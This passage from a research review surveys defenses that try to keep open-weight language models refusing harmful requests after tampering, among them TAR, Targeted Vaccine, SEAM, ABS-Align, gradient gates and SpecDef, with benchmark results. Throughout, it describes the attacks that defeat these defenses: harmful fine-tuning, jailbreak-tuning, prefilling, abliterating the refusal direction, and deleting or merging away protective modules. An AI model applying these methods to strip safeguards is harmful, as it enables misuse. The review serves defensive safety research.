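4. Perturb the hidden states of the drawn layers, and train those layers to produce the safe answers anyway.
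5. Recompute the probabilities at intervals, because the gradients change as the model learns.

The perturbation at layer l is

ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖g‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss on safe answers at that layer, ‖g‖ is the combined size of the gradients at all the drawn layers, and ρ sets the strength. If three layers have harmful-data gradients of size 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the program draws the first two and their safe-answer gradients have sizes 3 and 4, the combined size is 5. With ρ = 2, the perturbations have sizes 1.2 and 1.6.

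To test the result, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples of a film-review task, replacing some of them with harmful ones. The table gives harmful scores, including scores for Representation Noising and TAR, two other methods explained in the next two subsections.

| Harmful share | Ordinary safety training | Representation Noising | Vaccine | TAR | Targeted Vaccine |
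|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 26.6% | 23.8% | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 50.9% | 45.7% | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 48.3% |

Targeted Vaccine has the lowest score in every row with harmful data, and it lowers accuracy on the film reviews by about 2.5 points. However, nearly half of the answers were still unsafe at the highest share of harmful data. The attacks were also fairly mild. In the model with ordinary safety training, 100 harmful examples in 1,000 made only 30.9% of answers unsafe, a much smaller share than in the freezing experiments.

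The benefit varies by model. In the same test with 10% harmful data, replacing ordinary safety training with Targeted Vaccine lowered the score from 68.3% to 25.6% in Gemma-2-2B, but only from 2.6% to 2.4% in Qwen2-7B, where there was little damage to prevent.

Drawing more layers at each step lowered the harmful score in Llama-2-7B, but going beyond eight made little difference. The score was 20.4% with five layers, 15.0% with eight and 14.2% with 17. The drawn layers change at every step, so a run that trains eight at a time eventually trains many more. These figures therefore don't show that eight fixed layers would be enough.

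Liu and colleagues designed the method for a fine-tuning service. They did not test it against someone who downloads the weights and can choose a different training method, then keep adjusting it until the attack works.

### Scrambling harmful representations

Targeted Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing, but it is not designed to remove the hidden states that a harmful answer would draw on. Representation Noising, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model so that its hidden states on harmful text look like random noise. This should leave less information for a later attack to use.

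The number of layers the developer scrambles should matter a great deal. If the developer scrambled the states at layer 20 alone, layers 0–19 would still hold the information, and an attacker could retrain layer 20 to pass it on. BLOCK-EM failed in a similar way. It suppressed 20 features at one layer, but new features formed during training and replaced them.

Other groups found that Representation Noising gave limited protection. In the film-review experiment, it lowered the harmful score only from 30.9% to 26.6% when 10% of the data was harmful. It did better when the task was school mathematics, lowering the score from 69.7% to 36.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues applied five fine-tuning attacks to a Llama-2-7B model protected by this method, and afterward harmful prompts succeeded 74.5% of the time on average. The average was similar for an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at 72.5%, but the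 comparison is loose because the two base models differ.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is Tamirisa and colleagues' own method. It has two stages. In the first, the developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that makes it "unlearn" a dangerous subject. This safeguard does not have to resist tampering. In the second stage, the developer repeatedly attacks the model and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well:

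1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy is, using a loss L_TR that is high when the safeguard has failed.
3. Compute the change that would lower this loss, and apply it to the original weights instead of the copy.
4. In the same update, train the original weights on ordinary text to preserve the model's other abilities.

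The full objective is

min over θ of λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. The second loss is

L_retain = L_LM + ‖h_θ − h_0‖²

Here L_LM is the usual loss for predicting ordinary text. The other term keeps the hidden states h_θ on that text close to h_0, their values at the end of the first stage.

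Calculating step 3 exactly would require tracing how each original weight influenced every step of the simulated attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to each weight. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the attack adds 0.4, raising it to 0.9. If L_TR has a gradient of 2 at 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, TAR lowers the original weight by 0.2, to 0.3. The same attack would then end at 0.7. A stronger attack that added 0.8 would end at 1.1, past the 0.9 at which the first attack had succeeded, so the protection depends on how well the simulated attacks represent real ones.

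The choice of L_TR also matters. An earlier approach maximized the attacker's training loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this raised the loss sharply in the first few steps of an attack but left it low in later ones, so an attacker only had to keep training. For dangerous knowledge, they instead train the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually impeded the simulated attack at every step. For refusals, they use the direct preference optimization loss, which rewards the attacked copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

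The knowledge version of TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions that stand in for expertise in biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Random guessing scores 25%, and a lower score means a more effective safeguard. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method. The last column gives accuracy on unrelated exam subjects before any attack.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | Other subjects, no safeguard → TAR |
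|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, the attacks restored most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had. However, TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by about 11 points, which is a lot for a developer who wants people to use the model.

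Average results overstate a defense's strength against an attacker who can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Of the 26 attacks on the biology safeguard, 18 left accuracy at 30% or below, but four raised it to between 60% and 68%, close to the unprotected model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style attacks and against some learning rates not used in its training. They also show that training against particular weaknesses could patch them, though a developer can do that only before release.

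The refusal version was much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average (61.7% according to the paper's text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The protected model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR's strong results therefore apply to hiding knowledge and are little evidence that it can preserve refusals.

### How long the protection lasts

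Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in their preprint that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but they reduced this claim to hundreds of steps in the published version. The attacks in the published version also seem to have been stronger, because a simple unlearning method scored 65.8% on the biology questions after them, compared with 60.1% after the attacks in the preprint.

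Zhang's 2025 MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR against full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. TAR made the model harder to attack than one without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some starting points and failed from others. A developer who saw an attack fail once could wrongly conclude that the model was safe, even though an attacker could succeed by running it again from a different starting point.

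*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, examined this problem more generally. Casper and colleagues cite it as evidence that the result of a tampering test can depend on the attacker's training settings, that a safeguard which withstands one kind of tampering may fail against another, and that models which withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

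Developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the best defense that has held up in other groups' tests resists several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data may be harder, but Casper and colleagues are unsure whether this is a serious obstacle.

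### TamperBench

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *TAMPERBENCH*, using nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered its internal states while it was answering. For every pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, by more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's score from 59% to 18%.

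StrongREJECT scores the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, with high scores for those that are compliant, specific and convincing. At least one attack scored above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts and averaged 0.84.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and published. The TAR version did best in the worst case, scoring 0.12 below the unprotected model's 0.88. But before any attack, it answered only about 18% of the exam questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The other defense that showed some benefit was CRL, which separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless text. It reduced the damage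 done by harmless fine-tuning data from 0.35 to 0.26 but made no difference to the average malicious attack.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defenses, including the neuron-based method RSN-Tune, scored within 0.04 of the unprotected model. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine did worse than its paper suggests. On the Llama models, it reduced exam accuracy from about 40% to under 10%, roughly what guessing would give, and the average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

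These runs used the settings from each defense's original paper, so poor tuning might explain some of the failures. To check this, Hossain and colleagues tuned two of the defenses: a version of TAR, and Booster, which tries to reduce the effect of harmful updates. They tuned each defense against a weakened LoRA attack, with short training and only 2% harmful data, then tested it against both that attack and the full one.

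| Model | Defense | Score after the weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR | 0.39 → 0.22 |

Every version scored at least 0.82 against the full attack, so tuning made little difference. As with frozen layers, the protection is limited to light contamination, such as a few bad examples in a company's own training data.

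Larger models were no harder to attack. After fine-tuning on harmful examples with LoRA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues call these tests preliminary and did not test any defenses on the larger models.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA was almost as damaging as full fine-tuning across the 21 models in TamperBench, although it trains far fewer parameters. Full fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82 and LoRA averaged 0.81, so a defense gains little by making only full fine-tuning difficult. Lee and colleagues' frozen Llama model also stopped refusing under either method.

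The two methods can still produce different results against a particular defense, as TAR's uneven performance against LoRA-style attacks shows. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) therefore trains the model directly against LoRA attacks. A second neural network takes the model's internal activations on a harmful prompt and generates a LoRA update designed to make the model comply. Training alternates between improving this attacker and teaching the model to prefer refusals while the malicious update is in place. To protect the model's ordinary skills, *AntiDote* removes the update before training on general tasks.

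Generating an update is much faster than simulating a whole fine-tuning run, as TAR does, and lets the attacks adapt as the model improves. Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with up to 27 billion parameters against 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts and changes to weights. They report that AntiDote was up to 27.4% more robust than earlier methods and lowered general performance by less than 0.5%. TAR's first results also looked strong, and TamperBench did not include AntiDote, so another group still needs to check these figures, tuning the settings for each attack.

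### Attacks that need no training

A model trained to withstand fine-tuning may still be easy to attack in other ways. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and a "self-destructive" defense called SEAM. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. During hardening, it minimizes

cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

where g_harm is the gradient on harmful answers and g_ordinary is the gradient on ordinary ones. At −1, the two point in opposite directions, so a small step that lowers the loss on harmful data raises it on ordinary text. This protection takes effect only if the attacker follows the harmful gradient.

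Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks that involve no training. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In abliteration, the attacker edits the weights to remove the direction in the residual stream that mediates refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Defense | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
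|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration. TAR offered more, but its advantage is uncertain because the paper gives two different results, 33% and 77%, for it on a third set of prompts. The abliteration figures also overstate the success rate of a single edited model, because they count a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the attack worked. Ten versions chosen in advance on separate prompts still achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96.

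Simulating abliteration during the defense's training reduced the success of these attacks by 10–20%. Kuo and colleagues argue that the defenses remain vulnerable because they suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports the same kind of failure in three other models: an ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, a model that received safety training during pretraining, and a model with a self-destructive safeguard. Combining harmful prompts with prefilling, or removing refusal from the models' internal states, substantially increased harmful answers. The study recommends that developers test prompts, internal states and weights before any open release.

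### Spreading safety over more of the network

Abliteration and similar edits work because refusal depends on so little of the network. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to change that with a method called ABS-Align, which forces the rest of the model to learn refusal too:

1. Compare the model's activity on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, and rank the neurons that differ most.
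2. Freeze these neurons and switch off the highest-ranked ones.
3. Train the rest of the model to prefer safe answers.
4. Switch off the next group and keep training, until all the ranked neurons are off.
5. Switch them all back on.

The final model should have both its original safety neurons and new ones that learned to work without them. Here, freezing keeps the original neurons unchanged so that the developer can restore them.

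Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then attacked the hardened models by deleting safety neurons and, separately, by removing the refusal direction. The ranking in the neuron attack was new, so it targeted whatever neurons seemed important after the hardening. These are StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer:

| Model | Neurons deleted, original → ABS-Align | Refusal direction removed, original → ABS-Align |
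|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The protection remained fairly effective when the attacker anticipated it and ran three times as many rounds of deletion. Scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still far below those of the original models. General abilities changed little, and the models refused at most 4% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The refusal rate may be higher on unfamiliar prompts, because the training data included other prompts from the same collection.

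A control experiment on Gemma supports switching off the safety neurons. After the same training, the deletion score was 0.52 with no neurons switched off, 0.50 with random neurons switched off, 0.38 with all the safety neurons switched off at once, and 0.23 with the gradual method.

However, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning attacks, and they don't directly measure how widely the new model spreads its safety behavior. Having more neurons that support refusal might slow fine-tuning attacks, or it might make no difference, since training removed most refusals from Wei and colleagues' Llama-2 model even with most of its weights frozen. ABS-Align covers some attacks that fine-tuning defenses miss, but a developer can't yet rely on it against fine-tuning.

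### Leaving the knowledge out

The methods above are meant to guard or hide something the model has already learned. In filtered pretraining, the developer instead removes documents about a dangerous subject before training the model. An attacker who removes the model's refusals then gets a model that complies with requests but has learned little about the subject, so the attacker must also train it on that subject.

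Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data can build more durable safeguards when it removes whole scientific or engineering domains. It does not seem to work for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A model trained without any text about pathogens could still learn to write abusive messages from a few examples, so filtering does not replace defenses that protect refusal more generally.

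The main evidence for filtering comes from studies of biological threats. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used a filter that took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Casper and O'Brien helped write both the study and the review, so the review is not an independent check.

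Filtering has also failed at least once in a large model, when OpenAI's researchers applied their version to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish enough about what they removed for comparison. It is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, need stricter filters.

Even a successful filter does not stop a model from using information it is given. The model in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biological threats well when the prompt contained a relevant textbook or paper. Someone running an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine, and the developer cannot prevent this.

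The newest review is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Tse and colleagues write that filtering appears to be among the most durable defenses available, but they recommend combining it with others. They repeat the judgment of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tamper-resistant training is promising but has so far been difficult to make robust. According to their review, methods that encrypt parameters or tie a model to particular hardware have not been demonstrated at frontier scale.

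There is also little evidence about hardened weights at that scale. The largest hardened model in the studies above has 27 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. When Casper and colleagues published their review in early 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Tse and colleagues also advise developers to consider releasing a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. The company first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

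## Keeping part of a released model locked

Anyone who downloads hardened weights can still change them. A partially protected release leaves most of a model trainable but keeps a small part out of the downloader's reach. If this worked, a developer could enforce something like a frozen layer after release. The locked part would have to stop harmful fine-tuning while in place, and the downloader would have to be unable to remove it. Researchers have made more progress on the first requirement than on the second.

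### Ways to lock a component

The most obvious way to lock weights is to encrypt them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a model file format that encrypts the stored weights and protects the file's readable header with a digital signature. This controls who can open the file, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then copy them. Cryptographic methods can run a model without exposing its weights, but they are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use, according to *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Special hardware could hide the decrypted weights from the computer's owner, but the model would then run only on that hardware.

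A developer can also publish the weights in a transformed form that hides the originals. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) introduced TaylorMLP, which replaces a model's MLP weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that gives the same outputs. Users can run the model without seeing the original weights, but it runs up to eight times more slowly. Yang and colleagues managed to extract the original weights. They also proposed three formal definitions of security for such schemes. TaylorMLP fails even the weakest, which requires that no efficient attacker can recover the original weights. Hiding some weights would not by itself prevent harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker might be able to train the others.

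*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) publishes all of a model's weights but locks some of its capabilities so that only people with a secret key can use them. Earlier designs used a password in the prompt, and fine-tuning could often bring out the locked behavior without the password. The paper's models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters, are much smaller than the chat models in the freezing experiments.

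The remaining option is structural entanglement, which ties the protected part so closely to the rest of the network that deleting it breaks the model. Huang and colleagues suggest this for *Gradient Immunity*, the most detailed proposal so far.

### A gate that blocks harmful gradients

Huang and colleagues add a module called a Unidirectional Safety Gate after the model's final layer. The gate passes the model's internal state forward unchanged but blocks gradients from harmful training examples. Because backpropagation starts at the output, a gate at the top can keep those gradients from reaching any layer below it.

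The first part of the module is the cubic layer:

O(h) = ((hW)hᵀ)h

Here h is the residual stream at one token, written as a row of numbers, and W is a fixed square matrix. The product (hW)hᵀ is a single number, s, so the layer only rescales h, giving O(h) = s h.

To choose W, the developer runs a collection of harmful requests and answers through the model and records the states that reach the gate. The developer then finds directions perpendicular to all of these states, makes them the columns of a matrix V, and sets W = VVᵀ. This makes hW zero for every recorded state h and usually nonzero for other states.

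If G is the gradient arriving from above, the cubic layer passes down

(G hᵀ)(hWᵀ) + (h Gᵀ)(hW) + ((hWᵀ)hᵀ)G

Each term in the gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, which are equal because W is symmetric. When hW is zero, the gradient is zero, so that example does not update the layers below.

The cubic layer would ruin the model if it were used alone, because the rest of the network expects h, not s h. The second part, the Inverse Adapter, therefore reverses the rescaling. If y is the cubic layer's output, then

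h = y (yWyᵀ)^(−1/3)

This works because yWyᵀ equals s³, so the formula divides y by s. The adapter has no trainable weights.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the developer's collection contains one harmful state, (3, 0). The direction (0, 1) is perpendicular to it, so W keeps the second number and sets the first to zero. For a state (a, b), hW is (0, b) and s is b².

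| Example | h | hW | s | O(h) | After the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the collection | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | Undefined |
| Harmful, not in the collection | (3, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | (0.03, 0.001) | (3, 0.1) |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 4 | (4, 8) | (1, 2) |

In the first row, the gradient is zero, but the adapter cannot restore the state. A state of (5, 0) would also become (0, 0), so the output does not contain enough information to recover the original state.

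In the second row, the adapter restores the state, but the gradient is no longer blocked. The cubic layer and adapter together return their input exactly, so the gradient also passes through them unchanged. On the way back, the adapter multiplies the gradient's first component by 100, and the cubic layer then multiplies it by 0.01. The same cancellation happens wherever s is above zero, so the formulas can block a gradient or restore a state, but not both for the same example.

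### The threshold does the blocking

The version that Huang and colleagues tested has an explicit rule for the backward pass. It computes

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and sets the gradient to zero if r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise, the gradient passes. In the toy example, r is 0.03 for the second harmful state and 0.89 for the harmless one, so a threshold of 0.05 would separate them. Huang and colleagues introduce the rule because exact zeros become impossible as the collection grows, and because small leftover gradients can be amplified during backpropagation.

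The rule works much like the mask m in layer freezing, except that it blocks learning from particular examples rather than in particular layers. It has the same weakness after release, because someone could write a new training program that computes the same outputs without the rule. The gradients would then pass through, apart from rounding error.

### Results in six settings

Huang and colleagues tested the gate on two models with three collections of harmful examples. The attacker could train only the last five layers, all below the gate. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Antibody is a competing method designed to weaken harmful gradients before release.

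| Model | Harmful data | Before training | No defense | Antibody | Gate | Harmless examples that pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | JailbreakBench | 4% | 55% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 5% | 29% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | BeaverTails | 7% | 21.5% | 13.5% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JailbreakBench | 1% | 74% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 4% | 37% | 13% | 4% | 100% |
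| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 3.5% | 78% | 7% | 3.5% | 69% |

The success rate with the gate did not change in any setting, but the test almost guaranteed this. The developer set τ high enough to block every harmful example in a reference collection, and the attacker trained on examples from that same collection, so the gate removed the entire training signal. These results confirm that the rule works when the developer already has the attacker's data, but they provide little evidence of how it handles harmful examples the developer has never seen.

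Harmless and harmful examples are harder to separate in BeaverTails, so a threshold strict enough to block all the harmful ones also blocked 21% of the harmless ones in Qwen and 31% in Llama. The tutoring company might lose lessons about drugs or violence this way. Lowering τ would let more harmless examples through, along with some harmful ones.

Covering more kinds of harm makes the problem worse. In two dimensions, adding a second harmful state such as (1, 1) leaves no direction perpendicular to both. In the real models, the exact method ran out of directions after 13 to 91 harmful examples, depending on the model and dataset. An approximate version uses the directions in which the harmful states are weakest. On Qwen with BeaverTails, Huang and colleagues set the threshold to block 95% of harmful examples. All the harmless examples passed when the collection held about 200 harmful examples,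 but only a little over 60% passed when it held 500.

Training can also move harmful examples out of the blocked region. W is fixed, but the layers that produce h are not, so the gate has the same problem as a frozen layer whose inputs change. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on unfamiliar data with τ fixed, the gate still worked after small updates. Moderate updates reduced the share of harmless examples that passed the gate from 79% to 59%, and after large updates it blocked no harmful examples. The paper describes the data as harmless in one place and as including a few harmful examples in another. If the data was all harmless, an attacker could disable the gate before using any harmful data.

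### The attacks left out

All of these results depend on the paper's assumption that removing or replacing the gate takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues do not measure the resources needed to remove it, but they add that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead.

Removing the lock could take very little effort in the tested design. The gate is a separate module added to otherwise unchanged weights, so deleting both its parts would leave the original model. Casper and colleagues call it trivial to disable filters that a developer releases alongside an open-weight model, and an unfused gate seems little different. Someone could also train a LoRA adapter on an unprotected copy of Llama-3.1-8B and add it to the protected copy, since the two models give the same outputs.

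Huang and colleagues propose making the gate harder to remove by training a single fused block to replace both the Inverse Adapter and the layer after it. If a downloader then deleted the cubic layer, the fused block would receive states of the wrong size and the model would malfunction. They describe this as a preliminary feasibility check and give no results for attempts to remove the gate. The fused version also needs a transformer layer above the gate, but in the main experiments the gate comes after the last transformer layer.

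To test the assumption that the lock is hard to defeat, a developer could give a fused model to independent attackers and let them use their own training code and change anything in the file. The test would measure how much computing, time and expertise they need to make the model comply with harmful requests without damaging its other abilities, compared with the same attack on an unprotected copy. The assumption would be credible if skilled teams repeatedly had to rebuild much of the network. It would fail if one team found an easy method that others could reuse, as happened with TaylorMLP's claim to hide its weights.

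Even a gate that nobody could remove would not stop prefilling or abliteration, because the gate is designed to leave the model's answers unchanged. Kuo and colleagues used both attacks, which require no training, against hardened models.

### Sealing the paths that training uses

Other methods leave every weight open to change but try to make retraining slow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use the fact that many MLPs contain small switches whose gradient nearly disappears when their input is very negative. For the common SiLU function, the slope is 0.5 at an input of 0, about −0.05 at −4 and about −0.001 at −9. The method has three steps:

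1. Briefly train a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject.
2. Find the switches whose inputs rise most during this training.
3. Return to the original weights and train the model to keep those inputs very negative, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary skills.

The added penalty is the average of max(0, u − τ)², where u is a switch's input and τ is now a negative target. Training with this penalty changes ordinary weights, so the developer does not have to lock anything, but an attacker's training can push the inputs back up. In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing lowered the average size of the slope at the chosen switches from 0.40 to 0.31, and an attack raised it to 0.37.

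The protection was modest when Li and colleagues tested whether attackers could teach models facts about invented authors. They scored how readily each model reproduced the answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the defense lowered the highest score an attacker could reach while keeping the model useful from 50% to 28%. In Llama-3.1-8B, that score rose from 54% to 86%, so by this measure the defended model was easier to exploit.

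On questions about dangerous biology, the sealed model scored 34.1% after an attack, compared with 65.4% without a defense. But the score was 34.8% with RMU, an older unlearning method, so sealing added almost nothing. The attack was probably weak, since RMU had held up much worse in TAR's tests on a different model.

### Making training unstable

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces spectral deformation (SpecDef), a stronger way to resist ordinary training. SpecDef greatly enlarges the strongest directions in a few weight matrices and adds layers that shrink the results back, so the model's answers stay the same.

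Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by a and then by b, with both equal to 1. For an input of 1, the output is 1. If the training target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, one step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves both weights to 1.01 and the output to 1.02. If a is instead 1,000 and b is 0.001, the output is still 1, but the gradient for b is 1,000 times larger. The same step moves b to about 10 and the output to about 10,001. A learning rate small enough to avoid this would barely change most other weights in a full-size model, and rounding would erase some of the updates.

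Rosati and colleagues removed knowledge about dangerous biology from Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to restore it. Ordinary fine-tuning did so within about 120 steps. With SpecDef's multiplier at 10,000, every attempt damaged the model's language ability before restoring the knowledge. Some attacks aimed at harmful compliance still worked at 10,000, but none did at 1,000,000. Ten earlier defenses, including TAR and Representation Noising, all failed when the researchers varied the attacker's training settings.

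SpecDef also blocks harmless training, a serious drawback for an open release. The tutoring company could run the model but couldn't train it to tutor. SpecDef's protection is also easy to undo in principle, because a downloader can combine each enlarged matrix with the layer that compensates for it. In the toy model, that means multiplying 1,000 by 0.001.

Rosati and colleagues then proved a broader limit, under standard assumptions about the network. If a defense slows training by enlarging weights by up to a factor of M, an attacker who can add layers can reduce that factor to M^(1/k) by making the model about k times larger. With M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, the factor falls to 100. Even if the defender multiplies M by a thousand, the attacker's work grows only in proportion to k.

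Undoing the defense in a model with 360 million parameters required a model four to ten times larger than the protected version, depending on the multiplier. At the largest multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. This overhead might deter someone with little skill or computing power, and Rosati and colleagues consider such defenses useful against accidental damage. For security against determined attackers, they suggest studying hardware attestation, in which a chip proves what software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets a key holder compute only chosen results from encrypted data.

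## Testing a layer-based defense

TAR, layer freezing and several other defenses did well in their developers' tests and badly in later ones. Someone who has to judge a new defense, such as a provider deciding whether to rely on a freeze, can catch many of the same problems with this procedure:

1. Write down what the attacker may change and what result would count as a failure.
2. Run the attack on the undefended model to confirm that it works.
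3. Run it on the defended model with several different numbers of harmful examples.
4. Compare the defense with a control of the same size, such as a matched freeze.
5. Give an attacker the full details of the defense and let them design a new attack.
6. Measure refusals, unsafe answers, performance on ordinary tasks, and refusals of harmless prompts.
7. Repeat the tests with several random seeds and models.

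Most of these steps correspond to five checks that Lee and colleagues propose for any defense based on localization. Each check comes from a failure in their experiments.

| Check | Failure behind it |
|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defense | Adaptive attacks brought refusal to zero despite a freeze, and despite the deletion of an update's two strongest directions |
| Report the range in which it works | The Llama freeze held with 5 harmful examples and failed with 100 |
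| Test harmless prompts | One repair restored refusal to 98%, but the model then refused 66% of harmless prompts |
| Beat a matched control | Shrinking the update restored as much refusal as projecting it, against both adaptive attacks |
| Give the defender something to watch | A detector caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs |

The third failure came from adding the original model's refusal direction back into a damaged Qwen model. The original had refused 99% of harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so a test on harmful prompts alone would have made the repair look almost perfect. The fifth check matters after deployment, when the defender needs a measurement that changes if the defense stops working.

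### Stating the claim

A defense that holds against one attacker may fail against another, so any claim that a defense works has to specify the attacker. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

A similar claim for the frozen Llama model would be that Llama-3.1-8B with layers 0–17 frozen still refuses at least 74% of AdvBench prompts after LoRA training on 100 examples, five of them harmful. Another group can check this claim, which does not cover training on 15 harmful examples or someone who can unfreeze the layers.

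In a fine-tuning service, the attacker can upload data, query the fine-tuned model and submit another job. If the weights are released openly, the attacker can change anything about the model, so a test that covers only fine-tuning leaves out some of the easiest attacks, such as abliteration and prefilling.

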